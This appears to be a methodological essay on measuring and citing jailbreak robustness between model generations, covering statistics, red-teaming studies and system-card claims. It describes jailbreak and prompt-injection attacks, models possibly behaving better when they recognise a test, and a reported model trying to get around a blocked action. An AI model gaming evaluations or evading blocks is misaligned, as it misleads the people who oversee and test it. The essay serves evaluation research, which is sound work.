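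One reason for the difference is that Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks (which they call dynamic) because running them at this scale would cost too much. They note that these attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

Fable 5's result of zero may also depend heavily on its filters, because the API rejected every plain request in all five domains before the model generated an answer. The result therefore applies to the deployed system and may be weak evidence about the model behind the filters.

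Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 can be compared on the leaderboard because both had universal jailbreaks. Among the expert-guided variants, the number of universal biology jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more, and random search found more on it overall. Grok 4.5 was therefore better in biology and similar or worse elsewhere.

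The biology result is weaker than a fall from ten to zero suggests. The variants share building blocks, so a single fix could have stopped all ten. The 75% threshold also exaggerates small changes, because a variant that drops from 54 successes to 53 no longer counts as universal. The two models' tests were two weeks apart and had different limits on answer length, though Timm and colleagues found the shorter limit rarely cut off an answer.

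### Showing that a new model is no worse

Suppose attacks succeed on 12 of 100 goals against the older model and 13 of 100 against the newer one. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.83, but this doesn't show that there was no regression. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about −8 to +10 percentage points, so the newer model could be much more robust than the older one, or attacks could succeed on it almost twice as often.

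If a non-significant difference were enough to support a claim of "no regression", a developer could get one by testing fewer goals.

A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that any regression is small. Testers choose a non-inferiority margin, the smallest increase in ASR they would consider unacceptable. The newer model is non-inferior if the upper end of the interval for the increase is below the margin. The table shows how to interpret five possible intervals with a margin of 5 points.

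| 95% interval for the increase in ASR | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −8 to +10 points | Inconclusive |
| −3 to +4 points | Non-inferior |
| +1 to +4 points | Non-inferior, but slightly less robust |
| +6 to +14 points | Unacceptable regression |
| −9 to −2 points | Improvement |

Equivalence is a stricter claim than non-inferiority, because both ends of the interval must lie within the margin, here between −5 and +5 points. It is the right standard for a paper that claims two models are equally robust. A claim of no regression needs only non-inferiority, since an improvement of any size is consistent with it.

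In the example with 12 and 13 successes, the newer model would pass only with a margin of more than 10 points. Pairing the results by goal could narrow the interval. If 10 goals were jailbroken on both models, 2 only on the older one and 3 only on the newer one, the interval would be about −3.4 to +5.4 points, and the newer model would still narrowly fail with a 5-point margin.

Most such claims need a larger test. The next table gives the number of goals needed for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if both models have a true ASR of 12%. The paired column gives the number needed if the models also get different results on 5% of goals.

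| Margin | Goals per model, unpaired | Goals, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 660 | about 160 |
| 3 points | about 1,840 | about 440 |
| 2 points | about 4,150 | about 980 |

If no attack succeeds against either model, the result can support a claim of no regression but not a claim of improvement. For example, if attacks succeed on 0 of 300 goals against each model, the newer model's attack success rate is unlikely to be more than about 1.3 percentage points higher than the older model's. The newer model would therefore pass a no-regression test that allows an increase of up to 2 points.

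### Choosing the margin

Testers should set the margin according to how much harm an increase would do. One percentage point means 10,000 more successes per million attacks, which may be tolerable for mild insults but not for help with biological weapons. A single margin for all categories is therefore hard to defend. The starting rate also matters, because an increase of 5 points is modest if the old ASR was 40% but would more than triple an ASR of 2%.

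Medical researchers often require a new drug to keep at least half of the old one's benefit, and testers can set their margin the same way. If the previous release reduced the ASR from 20% to 12%, a margin of 8 points would allow the whole gain to disappear, while a margin of 4 points would protect half of it.

Small losses can also add up over several releases. If the margin is 3 points, four successive models could each pass and together raise the ASR by almost 12 points. To prevent this, developers can compare every new model with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed reference, such as the most robust earlier release.

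Testers should record the margin and their reasons for it before they see any results. Otherwise they could see the interval from −8 to +10 points and then choose a margin of 11 points to fit it. A very small margin is not useful if differences in judge error could produce a gap that large.

A claim of no regression should also include the test dates. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. Most models' scores were stable from early October to early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

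### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark has reached its floor when attacks succeed so rarely that it can no longer distinguish the models being compared. False alarms may keep that floor above zero. Timm and colleagues' judge flagged two of the 100 GPT-5.5 answers in the human check as jailbreaks, and reviewers rejected both. A measured attack success rate of 2% could therefore mean that no attack worked.

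When one test finds no difference between two models, a harder test may still show one. Cisco measured single-turn attack success rates of 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% for GPT-5.4. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the study used roughly 30,000 single-turn prompts on 15 models. If each model received about 2,000 prompts, chance could easily explain the 0.55-point gap. In multi-turn attacks, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

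Some newer benchmarks still find differences between leading models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed the chance that one jailbreak attempt would succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra as 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its test items private and uses both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

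When attack success on a benchmark is at or near zero for every model, a paper should give the counts and the upper bound for each model and state that the test does not rank them. FAR.AI's results, for example, could be reported as "None of the 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided static variants was a universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. This test does not show which model is more robust." Developers can still use such a benchmark to detect serious regressions, such as a sudden rise from zero to 20 successes in 300.

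## Does a better score mean that the model is harder to jailbreak in general?

A better score shows that a model resists the attacks in the test better. The gain may also extend to untested attacks, depending on how the developer achieved it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably should help against many attacks, while blocking a few well-known prompts helps only against those prompts. Both lower the attack success rate (ASR), so readers can't tell from the rate alone which method the developer used.

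### Known attacks stop working

Once researchers publish an attack, developers can train their models to refuse it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 inside a role-play template from a 2023 paper. Eleven of the models refused every request. But none of the 22 had a perfect score when Wang and colleagues averaged the results over three published templates, so even those eleven failed at least sometimes against another template.

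Xu and colleagues point out that most attacks still rely on strategies that people devise, and that the resulting prompts reuse the same patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

Suppose a test uses ten static attacks, each of which succeeds on 20% of goals against the older model. The developer blocks six completely and leaves the other four unblocked. The average ASR falls from 20% to 8%, a reduction of 60%, but anyone who uses one of the other four attacks still succeeds on 20% of goals. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that strong ones bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

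Blocking known attacks is still worthwhile because many people who misuse chatbots probably copy a public jailbreak instead of inventing one. But the result supports a claim about public attacks, not about jailbreaks in general.

### Public goals and judges

Developers may also have trained on a benchmark's public goals, which could partly explain why the newer models' average lead shrank on new goals in Xu and colleagues' survey. Similarly, if developers use a public judge during training, a model could become better at producing answers that the judge rates as safe without those answers becoming less harmful.

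One solution is to keep some of the test secret. MLCommons divides its general safety benchmark, which has more than 24,000 prompts per language, into a public practice set and a private test set. Testers can compare a model's results on the two to estimate how much of an improvement carries over to goals that the developer hasn't seen. Suppose the ASR falls from 20% to 8% on public goals but only from 20% to 15% on private ones. If the testers divided the goals at random, only about 5 of the 12 points carry over.

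Keeping attack prompts secret makes results harder to check. Maple and colleagues show theirs only to authorised reviewers, so other readers can't look for flaws such as the borderline requests that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a published list. The prompts also become less secret with use, since anyone who tests a hosted model sends them to its provider.

Another solution is to generate a new set of prompts for each round of testing, as JBDistill does. The new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers have to run both models on the same set to compare their scores. Publishing each set after its replacement is ready would let outsiders check old results without revealing the current prompts.

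### Changing the system prompt

Testers often attack a model in its default configuration, but companies that build products on it usually add their own system prompt. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this difference matters. In the paper, an "operational state" is the condition that instructions and earlier conversation put a model in before it receives a harmful request.

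The researchers compared the default state with five others, each created by a system prompt describing one of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. None of these system prompts related to safety. The researchers ran three attacks on seven open models at temperature 0, using 50 goals. They wrote the attack prompts against the default state, then sent the same prompts in all six states. Without an attack, no request succeeded in any state.

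The largest increase was for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where a prompt describing a conscientious personality raised the ASR from 2% to 58%. The largest decrease was for Llama 3.1 8B, where a prompt describing an agreeable personality lowered it from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt gave a higher ASR than the default.

If the default were no different from the other five states, it would have the highest ASR about one time in six, and at least one other state would have a higher ASR in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The last result is close to that, so it is little evidence that default tests make models look too robust. Averaged over all the results, the personality prompts raised the ASR by less than half a percentage point. The more important finding is that the ASR in one state can be a poor guide to the ASR in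 another.

This can change a comparison between generations. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are successive releases of the same size. In the table, the search attack uses the probabilities the model assigns to words, and the evolutionary attack repeatedly varies prompts written by people.

| System prompt | Search attack, Llama 3 | Search attack, Llama 3.1 | Evolutionary attack, Llama 3 | Evolutionary attack, Llama 3.1 |
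|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 90% | 0% | 54% |
| Openness | 84% | 82% | 0% | 58% |
| Conscientiousness | 76% | 86% | 0% | 42% |
| Extraversion | 80% | 38% | 0% | 36% |
| Agreeableness | 72% | 52% | 0% | 2% |
| Neuroticism | 72% | 72% | 0% | 48% |

Under the search attack, the newer model is slightly worse in the default state but far better with the extraversion prompt. Under the evolutionary attack, it is 54 points worse in the default state but only 2 points worse with the agreeableness prompt.

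Some of these effects did not recur with other goals. Park and colleagues repeated the search attack on two more public lists, and Llama 3.1 was less robust than Llama 3 in every state on both, by 13 to 55 points. The jump from 2% to 58% for Llama 2 also disappeared, and its ASR was 0% in all six states. They judged these attacks by keyword matching, which in their own check wrongly counted 53.2% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 4.8% for the GPT-4 judge in the main experiment. The gaps between the Llama models are therefore uncertain, but false positives can't explain the 0% results for Llama 2.

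The exact wording of the prompt also matters. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the agreeableness prompt lowered the search attack's ASR from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. Park and colleagues emphasise that the five traits kept the same order when reworded. But for someone testing a single system prompt, the paraphrases reversed the conclusion about whether that prompt helped.

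They also tried 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a data analyst or an English tutor. The ASR on the same model ranged from 4% to 64% across the roles. On the smaller Llama 2 model, it ranged from 10% to 86%, compared with the default 2%.

Park and colleagues suggest reporting a model's stability alongside its ASR:

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ASR across states)

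Under the search attack, Llama 3 has a stability score of 0.88 and Llama 3.1 has a score of 0.62. This score alone can't be used to show that a model is hard to jailbreak, because a model that can always be jailbroken is also perfectly stable. Vicuna, for example, scores 0.98, but its attack success rate (ASR) is between 94% and 98% in every state.

All seven models are at least two years old, and the effect may be smaller in current systems, especially those with separate filters. The study is still a good reason for testers to run both generations with several system prompts that customers use, and to report the range as well as the average.

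### Attackers improve too

A new model may score better on a test because the attacker is now less capable relative to it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, using more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part, then ran two adaptive attacks on 50 HarmBench goals. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals on which at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeded, using the better of the two attacks for each pair.

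They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. What mattered most was the capability gap between them:

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the logit of the ASR to this gap. The median line was:

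logit(ASR) = 1.5 × capability gap − 0.7

This invented example applies the median line to an older model that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro and a newer one that scores 80%. One attacker also scores 60%, and another scores 80%.

| Predicted ASR | Older model (60%) | Newer model (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacker (60%) | 33% | 10% |
| Newer attacker (80%) | 68% | 33% |

Testers who keep the older attacker would see the ASR fall from 33% to 10%. But if attackers improve as fast as the models, each generation has an ASR of 33% against the attacker of its time. The older model also becomes twice as easy to break when the newer attacker appears, even though nobody has changed the model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to re-test deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model. A claim about robustness should also state its date, because a newer attacker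 can make it false.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), a later version of the study, expanded it to more than 600 pairs and four attacks, and replaced "laws" with "trends" in the title. The main pattern held, but four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability predicted. Later Llama releases did not keep this advantage. Capability therefore only partly explains robustness, and a developer can lose the benefit of strong safety training while making a model more capable.

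Panfilov and colleagues forecast from the original results that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They acknowledge that their attacks cover only some human tactics, and that people can reuse a successful trick on other requests. Davies is less optimistic about defence. In his team's experience, attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it". AISI's result fits both accounts, since the experts took forty times as long but still succeeded.

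Panfilov and colleagues also found a much closer relationship between the target model's capability and attack success than Davies' competition data showed, but they excluded the early Llama models from the fit and used automated attackers. People in a competition can concentrate on whatever weakness they find, so their success may depend less on the target's general capability.

### Does the score just measure capability?

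*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raises a broader objection to safety benchmarks. If scores rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can present gains in capability as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, they combined results from a dozen capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Several older tests of robustness to misleading or altered text largely measured capability, with correlations of up to 0.82.

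Ren and colleagues found that jailbreak scores correlated negatively with capability, at −0.31 for jailbreaks written by people, −0.43 for tree search and −0.28 for a suffix attack. They had converted every result so that a higher score meant a safer model, so more capable models tended to be slightly easier to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues cite this result as agreeing with their finding that capable targets are harder to break, but it appears to contradict it.

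The relationship between capability and jailbreak resistance may have changed since Ren and colleagues studied it. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between capability and resistance to the three jailbreak templates. In an expanded group of 41 models, the correlation was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. These figures don't establish a trend, because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance and the attacks differ from those that Ren and colleagues used. But they suggest that capability alone is a poor explanation for a large gain.

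The developer seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers with at least three models each. After adjusting for capability, they found that differences between developers accounted for about 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak rankings. They don't claim that this is causal, but it fits Davies' view that progress comes mainly from targeted investment.

Greater capability can also make each successful jailbreak more serious. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 might help with weapon design in ways GPT-2 couldn't. If the attack success rate falls by half but each success gives an attacker much more useful help, the newer model is harder to jailbreak but may still be more dangerous.

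### Recognising an attack or a test

A model might refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, whatever the prompt asks for. Maple and colleagues found that three of their five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests. They suggest such refusals as one possible reason, and note that some developers may train models to reject anything in a jailbreak format, including harmless requests. Such a model would do well against familiar formats but might be no better against an attack that resembles an ordinary question.

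There are other possible explanations for the three results, including genuine robustness, errors by the judge and a failure to understand the altered prompts. Testers can separate some of these by putting harmless requests through the same transformations:

- If the model refuses them, it is probably reacting to the format.
- If its answers make no sense, it probably can't read the transformed text.
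- If it answers them properly but refuses the harmful versions, that is much better evidence of robustness.

Separately, a model that can tell when it is being evaluated might refuse more often during the evaluation, which would make the ASR too low. If newer models are better at recognising evaluations, the error would also exaggerate their improvement.

Neither Maple and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested for this. The increases that Park and colleagues found with everyday role prompts are what one would expect if a model behaved better in a bare test environment. But they suggest a simpler explanation, that safety training may work less well outside the default state. That explanation seems more likely for Llama 2, a 2023 model.

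Testers could check for test recognition directly by running the same attacks in a typical benchmark setting and in a realistic one, with a customer's system prompt and an ordinary conversation beforehand. A higher ASR in the realistic setting would be a warning sign, though the added context could also raise the ASR for other reasons. To tell these explanations apart, testers would have to vary only the cues that suggest an evaluation.

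### The case that gains do generalise

There is good evidence that some improvements extend beyond the test that revealed them. Gemma 4 resisted most of the attacks that Mitra had evolved on earlier Gemma models. Mitra's program generated those attacks for the study, so Google is unlikely to have blocked them one by one.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence from two different tests. One measures how much of a set of 44 harmful tasks a model completes when it can use tools over several steps. The other is the test with three jailbreak templates, in which the model only writes text. After adjusting for capability, models that were safer on one test tended to be safer on the other, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. If each test measured only familiarity with its own prompts, we wouldn't expect the scores to correlate this strongly.

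The 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and it includes zero under favourable assumptions about two models that couldn't complete the first test. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, and both use judges from OpenAI. Resistance to prompt injection correlated only 0.21 with jailbreak resistance, so a gain on one type of safety test may not carry over to another. The study also compares different models at one time, which is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer replaces a model with its successor.

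Panfilov and colleagues also found some regularity across developers. A curve they fitted to the open Qwen2.5 models closely matched the ASRs of commercial reasoning models that they had left out of the fit. This would be surprising if robustness depended only on which individual prompts each developer had blocked.

I expect a large gain across varied attacks to extend to similar attacks and goals, but not necessarily to the most effective attack someone can find. An attacker needs only one method that works, and even the models with the best averages in Xu and colleagues' survey were weak against particular attacks.

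### Wording the scope of a claim

Authors should state the limits of a test in the sentence that reports the improvement, because readers may see only that sentence. The table shows how the wording depends on what the testers did.

| What the testers did | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Ran ten published static attacks | "Resists ten published static attacks better" | "Resists jailbreaks better" |
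| Used only English | "In English" | "For users worldwide" |
| Sent one prompt per conversation | "In single-turn attacks" | "In conversation" |
| Left the filters on | "The deployed system is more robust" | "The model's training is more robust" |
| Used only the default system prompt | "With the default system prompt" | "In customers' products" |
| Attacked an open model through prompts | "Against prompt-based attacks" | "Against misuse" |

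The last row matters because, as Davies notes, people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards altogether.

Authors should also list important conditions they didn't test. Maple and colleagues state that their benchmark leaves out multi-turn attacks, images, systems that use tools, and attacks that change a model's weights or training data. Nguyen and colleagues write that their results cannot establish what would happen with deployed systems, other languages or a wider range of harmful requests. They add that a low score from one judge doesn't guarantee safety, and that a high score isn't evidence of actual harm.

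A complete claim might read, "In single-turn English tests in October 2026, with filters on and the default system prompt, ten published static attacks succeeded on 12 of 100 fraud goals against the new model, compared with 20 of 100 against the old one." A title or headline is too short for all of that, so it should keep the test condition most likely to affect the result. For GPT-5.4, that would be "single-turn", because its ASR in Cisco's tests was nine times as high in multi-turn attacks.

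## How should a paper cite someone else's claim of improvement?

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content in the company's internal evaluations. That sentence names the two models and the tester, but it doesn't give either model's rate. An 82% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 9% or from 1% to 0.18%.

The sentence is also about disallowed requests in general, and a model can get much better at refusing plain requests without getting better at resisting attacks. A paper that cites the figure as "82% harder to jailbreak" therefore makes a claim that OpenAI did not. A careful writer would look for the two rates in the technical report OpenAI published at the same time. Without them, a paper can still cite the 82% as OpenAI's own figure if it tells readers that the baseline is missing.

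Writers usually find claims of improvement in an abstract, a launch post or a news story, and these tend to omit some of the conditions under which the claim holds. Writers should therefore cite the document in which the testers describe the test.

### From the headline to the test

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". A paper citing this claim should not change it to "statistically significantly more robust", because OpenAI uses "significantly" for many improvements in the overview and probably just means "much". When OpenAI discusses a significance result in the system card, for a small loss on one image test, it writes "statistically significant".

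The card describes two jailbreak tests and a prompt injection test by the outside company Gray Swan. The table lists the information in the card's text about each test.

| | Static jailbreaks | Multi-turn jailbreaks | Gray Swan's prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol | "Earlier models" | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Test set | Biology, violence and cybersecurity; size not given | Subjects and size not given | 1,810 selected attacks |
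| Attacks | Fixed prompts from attacker models, half from one kept out of training | Attackers that adapt over several turns, also kept out of training | Instructions hidden in material that the model reads |
| Judge | Not named | Not named, but the scoring standard is described | Not named |
| 95% interval | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards around the model | Off | Off | On for Astra, not specified for GPT-5.6 Sol |
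| Tester | OpenAI | OpenAI | Gray Swan, in collaboration with OpenAI |

A detail missing from a paper's description of a test may still appear in a figure, caption or appendix. Writers should check those before calling the detail undisclosed. If they haven't checked, they should write only that the description of the test doesn't give it.

The entry about attacks matters most when comparing generations. The static prompts came from attacker models, such as OpenAI's automated red-teaming system GPT-Red, that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol.

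An extreme example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 prompts, and 200 of them work on each of two equally robust models, with success on one model independent of success on the other. If the testers resend only the 200 prompts that worked on the older model, at temperature 0, the older model refuses none of them and the newer one refuses about 160, or 80%. Choosing the prompts that worked on the newer model would reverse the result.

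OpenAI does not describe selecting prompts this way, so the bias in its test is probably much smaller. But Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the system under test, from transfer attacks, developed on a different one. In the static test, the older models faced something close to direct attacks, while Astra faced transfer attacks. Part of Astra's lead may come from that difference.

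The held-out attacker does not solve this problem, because its prompts also targeted earlier models. It checks whether Astra has merely learned the habits of the attackers used in its training. The multi-turn test is better evidence here because its attackers respond to Astra's own answers, and OpenAI reports an improvement on that test too. A paper citing the card for a gain between generations should rely mainly on the multi-turn result. If it also cites the static result, it should mention where the prompts came from.

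### Carrying over the denominator and conditions

In the multi-turn test, OpenAI counts the model as successful at n attempts only if none of the n attacks gets unsafe help. The score therefore falls as n grows, so a citation without n would be nearly meaningless.

The prompt-injection results show how much this matters. One system card gives two success rates for attacks on Astra that were hidden in outside material, and one rate is about forty times the other. In OpenAI's automated test, 0.21% of attacks succeeded, counted per query. In Gray Swan's test, the estimated rate was 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario.

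The reductions from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra also differ. The rate fell by 94% in OpenAI's test (from 3.77% to 0.21%) and by 69% in Gray Swan's (from 27.0% to 8.5%). A writer who skimmed the card and paired Gray Swan's 27.0% with OpenAI's 0.21% would report a reduction of 99%, which neither test showed.

A citation should also state what the testers counted as success. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. Testers could measure that rate very precisely and still learn nothing about safety. Real tests use more sensible definitions, but these vary. OpenAI reports its static result as the share of attacks that the model refused to help with, while its multi-turn test scores whether an answer could meaningfully facilitate harm.

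A paper that cites a source's numbers has to include the source's caveats too, because they often rule out the most natural reading of those numbers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. In the system card, OpenAI warns that results on deliberately adversarial prompts do not represent real traffic, and that the jailbreak section measures only one layer of protection. Without those caveats, a reader might conclude that the model helps with 41% of harmful cybersecurity requests, which would greatly exaggerate how often customers get such help.

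### Checking a broad claim against the detailed results

A summary usually covers more than any single test. In the Astra card, OpenAI claims a Pareto improvement on harmful and harmless requests, and also claims that the model performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. Both claims come from the section on challenging prompts drawn from real use.

OpenAI later added an appendix, mainly to describe two smaller models. It also includes further results for Astra, which are less uniform. The table shows the scores as error rates.

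| Test, without the full production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, severe biology requests | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answers, dual-use biology requests | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Refusals of harmless biology requests | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Unsafe results, cybersecurity requests from real chats | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Unsafe results, cybersecurity tasks in synthetic environments | 0.2% | 0.8% |
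| Unsafe results, cybersecurity tasks in semi-synthetic environments | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Astra is much safer than its predecessor on harmful biology requests, but it refuses harmless ones twice as often. It does slightly worse on two of the three cybersecurity tests. The appendix tables have no uncertainty intervals, so some of these changes could be due to chance. OpenAI may also count a loss of about one percentage point as "on par".

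These results don't contradict the jailbreak claim, because they come from different requests. A model can resist attacks much better and still answer slightly more of the doubtful requests that don't involve an attack. The results show why a paper should write "OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement on its tests of challenging prompts" rather than "Astra is safer and less restrictive". The second version is false for harmless biology requests if the appendix figures are right.

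### Separating the tester from the publisher

A paper that cites a claim of improvement should say who measured the result. A developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and benefits when its new model looks better. Its figures may still be accurate, and it can run tests that outsiders usually can't, such as attacking the model directly with the filters switched off.

The tester and the publisher can be different organisations. Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, but the result appears in OpenAI's system card, and OpenAI could have left it out. The wording "Gray Swan found, as OpenAI reports," identifies both the tester and the publisher, whereas "independent tests found" would hide OpenAI's role.

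A developer's statement that outsiders tested its model is weaker evidence of improvement than the outsiders' own results. OpenAI, for example, bases its claim about jailbreaks partly on internal and external testing. A paper should not describe that improvement as independently confirmed unless the writer has found the external testers' results for both models and checked that they compared the same thing. The testers may have looked only for weaknesses in the new model so that the developer could fix them, which is useful but doesn't measure a change from the old model.

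If a developer's result and an outsider's result disagree, a paper should report both, along with the conditions of each test. The developer may have tested without filters, for example, while the outsider attacked the public service. Averaging the results would hide the disagreement, which may be the most informative part.

### Why rates from different papers should stay apart

Two papers will rarely meet the two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing ASRs. Yet when no single study covers both models, writers are most tempted to take the older model's ASR from one paper and the newer model's from another and report the difference.

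In this invented example, Paper A uses a strong attack and Paper B a weak one. Both test the same two models, and both find that the newer model's attack success rate is about a sixth lower.

| Source of the rates | Older model | Newer model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 225 of 900 (25%) | 17% lower |
| Paper B | 54 of 900 (6%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 17% lower |
| Older from A, newer from B | 30% | 5% | 83% lower |
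| Older from B, newer from A | 6% | 25% | More than four times as high |
| All counts added together | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 2.7 times as high |

Picking one rate from each paper gives a misleading comparison. Adding the counts does too, because most of the newer model's goals come from the paper with the strong attack. The safe way to use both papers is to report the change within each one. Here, a writer could state that two studies with different attacks both found a reduction of about 17%.

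The same caution applies to documents from the same company. In the Astra card, OpenAI advises against comparing the card's scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It also says that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the September 2026 card may therefore differ from the model that OpenAI launched under that name, so a citation should give the card's date as well as the model's name.

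Sometimes a writer can check whether a test has changed. The GPT-5.6 card and the Astra card both give biology results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all six figures for unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals are identical. This is some evidence that the test stayed the same. If it did, unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 10.0% for GPT-5.2, which appears only in the older card, to 0.2% for Astra. But the figures could also be identical because OpenAI copied the old results instead of rerunning the older models. A paper that makes this comparison should say that it combines results from two cards and explain why the writer thinks the tests match.

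### Which version of the document?

Online documents can change after someone cites them. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and had added six entries to its change log by September 29. One entry corrects health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Another announces updated versions of several alignment tests, which measure whether a model respects restrictions. The main text still reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs, while the appendix gives 7.3% for the updated test. Two papers could therefore cite the same card and correctly copy different figures for the same model.

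Preprints raise the same problem. The outside study of Anthropic's models discussed earlier first covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and used three judges. The revised version added Fable 5.1 and replaced the three judges with a panel of five.

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 |
| Votes needed to confirm a success | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
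| Confirmed successes against Opus 4.8, all attacks | 1,620 | 1,315 |
| Confirmed successes against Fable 5, all attacks | 702 | 620 |
| Iterative refinement against Fable 5 | 162 (4.30%) | 177 (4.70%) |

The change of judges was an improvement. One judge on the old panel had confirmed 99–100% of the attempts it saw, so the majority rule in practice required only one of the other two judges to agree. The five new judges confirmed between 20.0% and 66.5% of flagged attempts, and none of them can decide a result alone.

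Confirmed successes fell by 19% for Opus 4.8 and 12% for Fable 5 overall, but those from iterative refinement against Fable 5 rose by 9%, so the new panel was not simply stricter. The reported percentages imply about 3,770 attempts in both versions of that test, so the judges' verdicts seem to have changed rather than the attacks. A paper that cites the 702 successes without a version number gives readers a figure they will not find in the current text.

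The conclusion changed more than the counts did. In the earlier version, the newer of two models was about half as vulnerable to attacks, and a writer could reasonably have cited this as progress between generations. In the revised version, the newest of three models has the highest ASR on the attacks tested on all three. Anyone who still cites the earlier version as evidence of a trend towards safer Anthropic models leaves out the newer result that goes against it.

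A revision can also leave a document inconsistent with itself. The revised study contains several statements that don't match its own figures:

| Statement in the text | Figures in the same version |
|---|---|
| Among answered attempts, the tree-search gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is "exactly zero" | 9.74% and 12.07% |
| The persuasion gap between those models is 16-fold | 33 and 597 successes, an 18-fold gap |
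| Tree-search successes on child-safety goals "more than halved" | 10.17% to 5.49%, a fall of 46% |
| Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of its worst attack family | 8.52% succeeded, so it resisted 91% |
| Fable 5.1 gave back "most of" Fable 5's gain | 8.19%, which is above Opus 4.8's 5.76% |

The 89% appears in the same sentence of the earlier version, so the author probably forgot to update it after the new panel had judged the attempts. The phrase "exactly zero" can't have come from that version, which has no results for Fable 5.1. It may come from an intermediate analysis.

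The last four errors are small or easy to spot, but "exactly zero" supports the author's argument about the newer attacker model. A writer who repeats the argument without checking the table would repeat the error.

When a paper's text and table disagree, writers should check the figures elsewhere in the paper. Here the abstract and the discussion both give 9.7% and 12.1%, which match the table's figures, so the table is almost certainly right. A paper citing the result should use those figures and briefly mention the discrepancy, so that readers who find the other statement don't think the citation is wrong. Asking the author is better still, since the answer may lead to a correction.

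### Three citations rewritten

The first poor citation repeats a developer's result without any of its context: "GPT-6 Astra blocks 91.5% of jailbreaks, up from 59% for the previous model."

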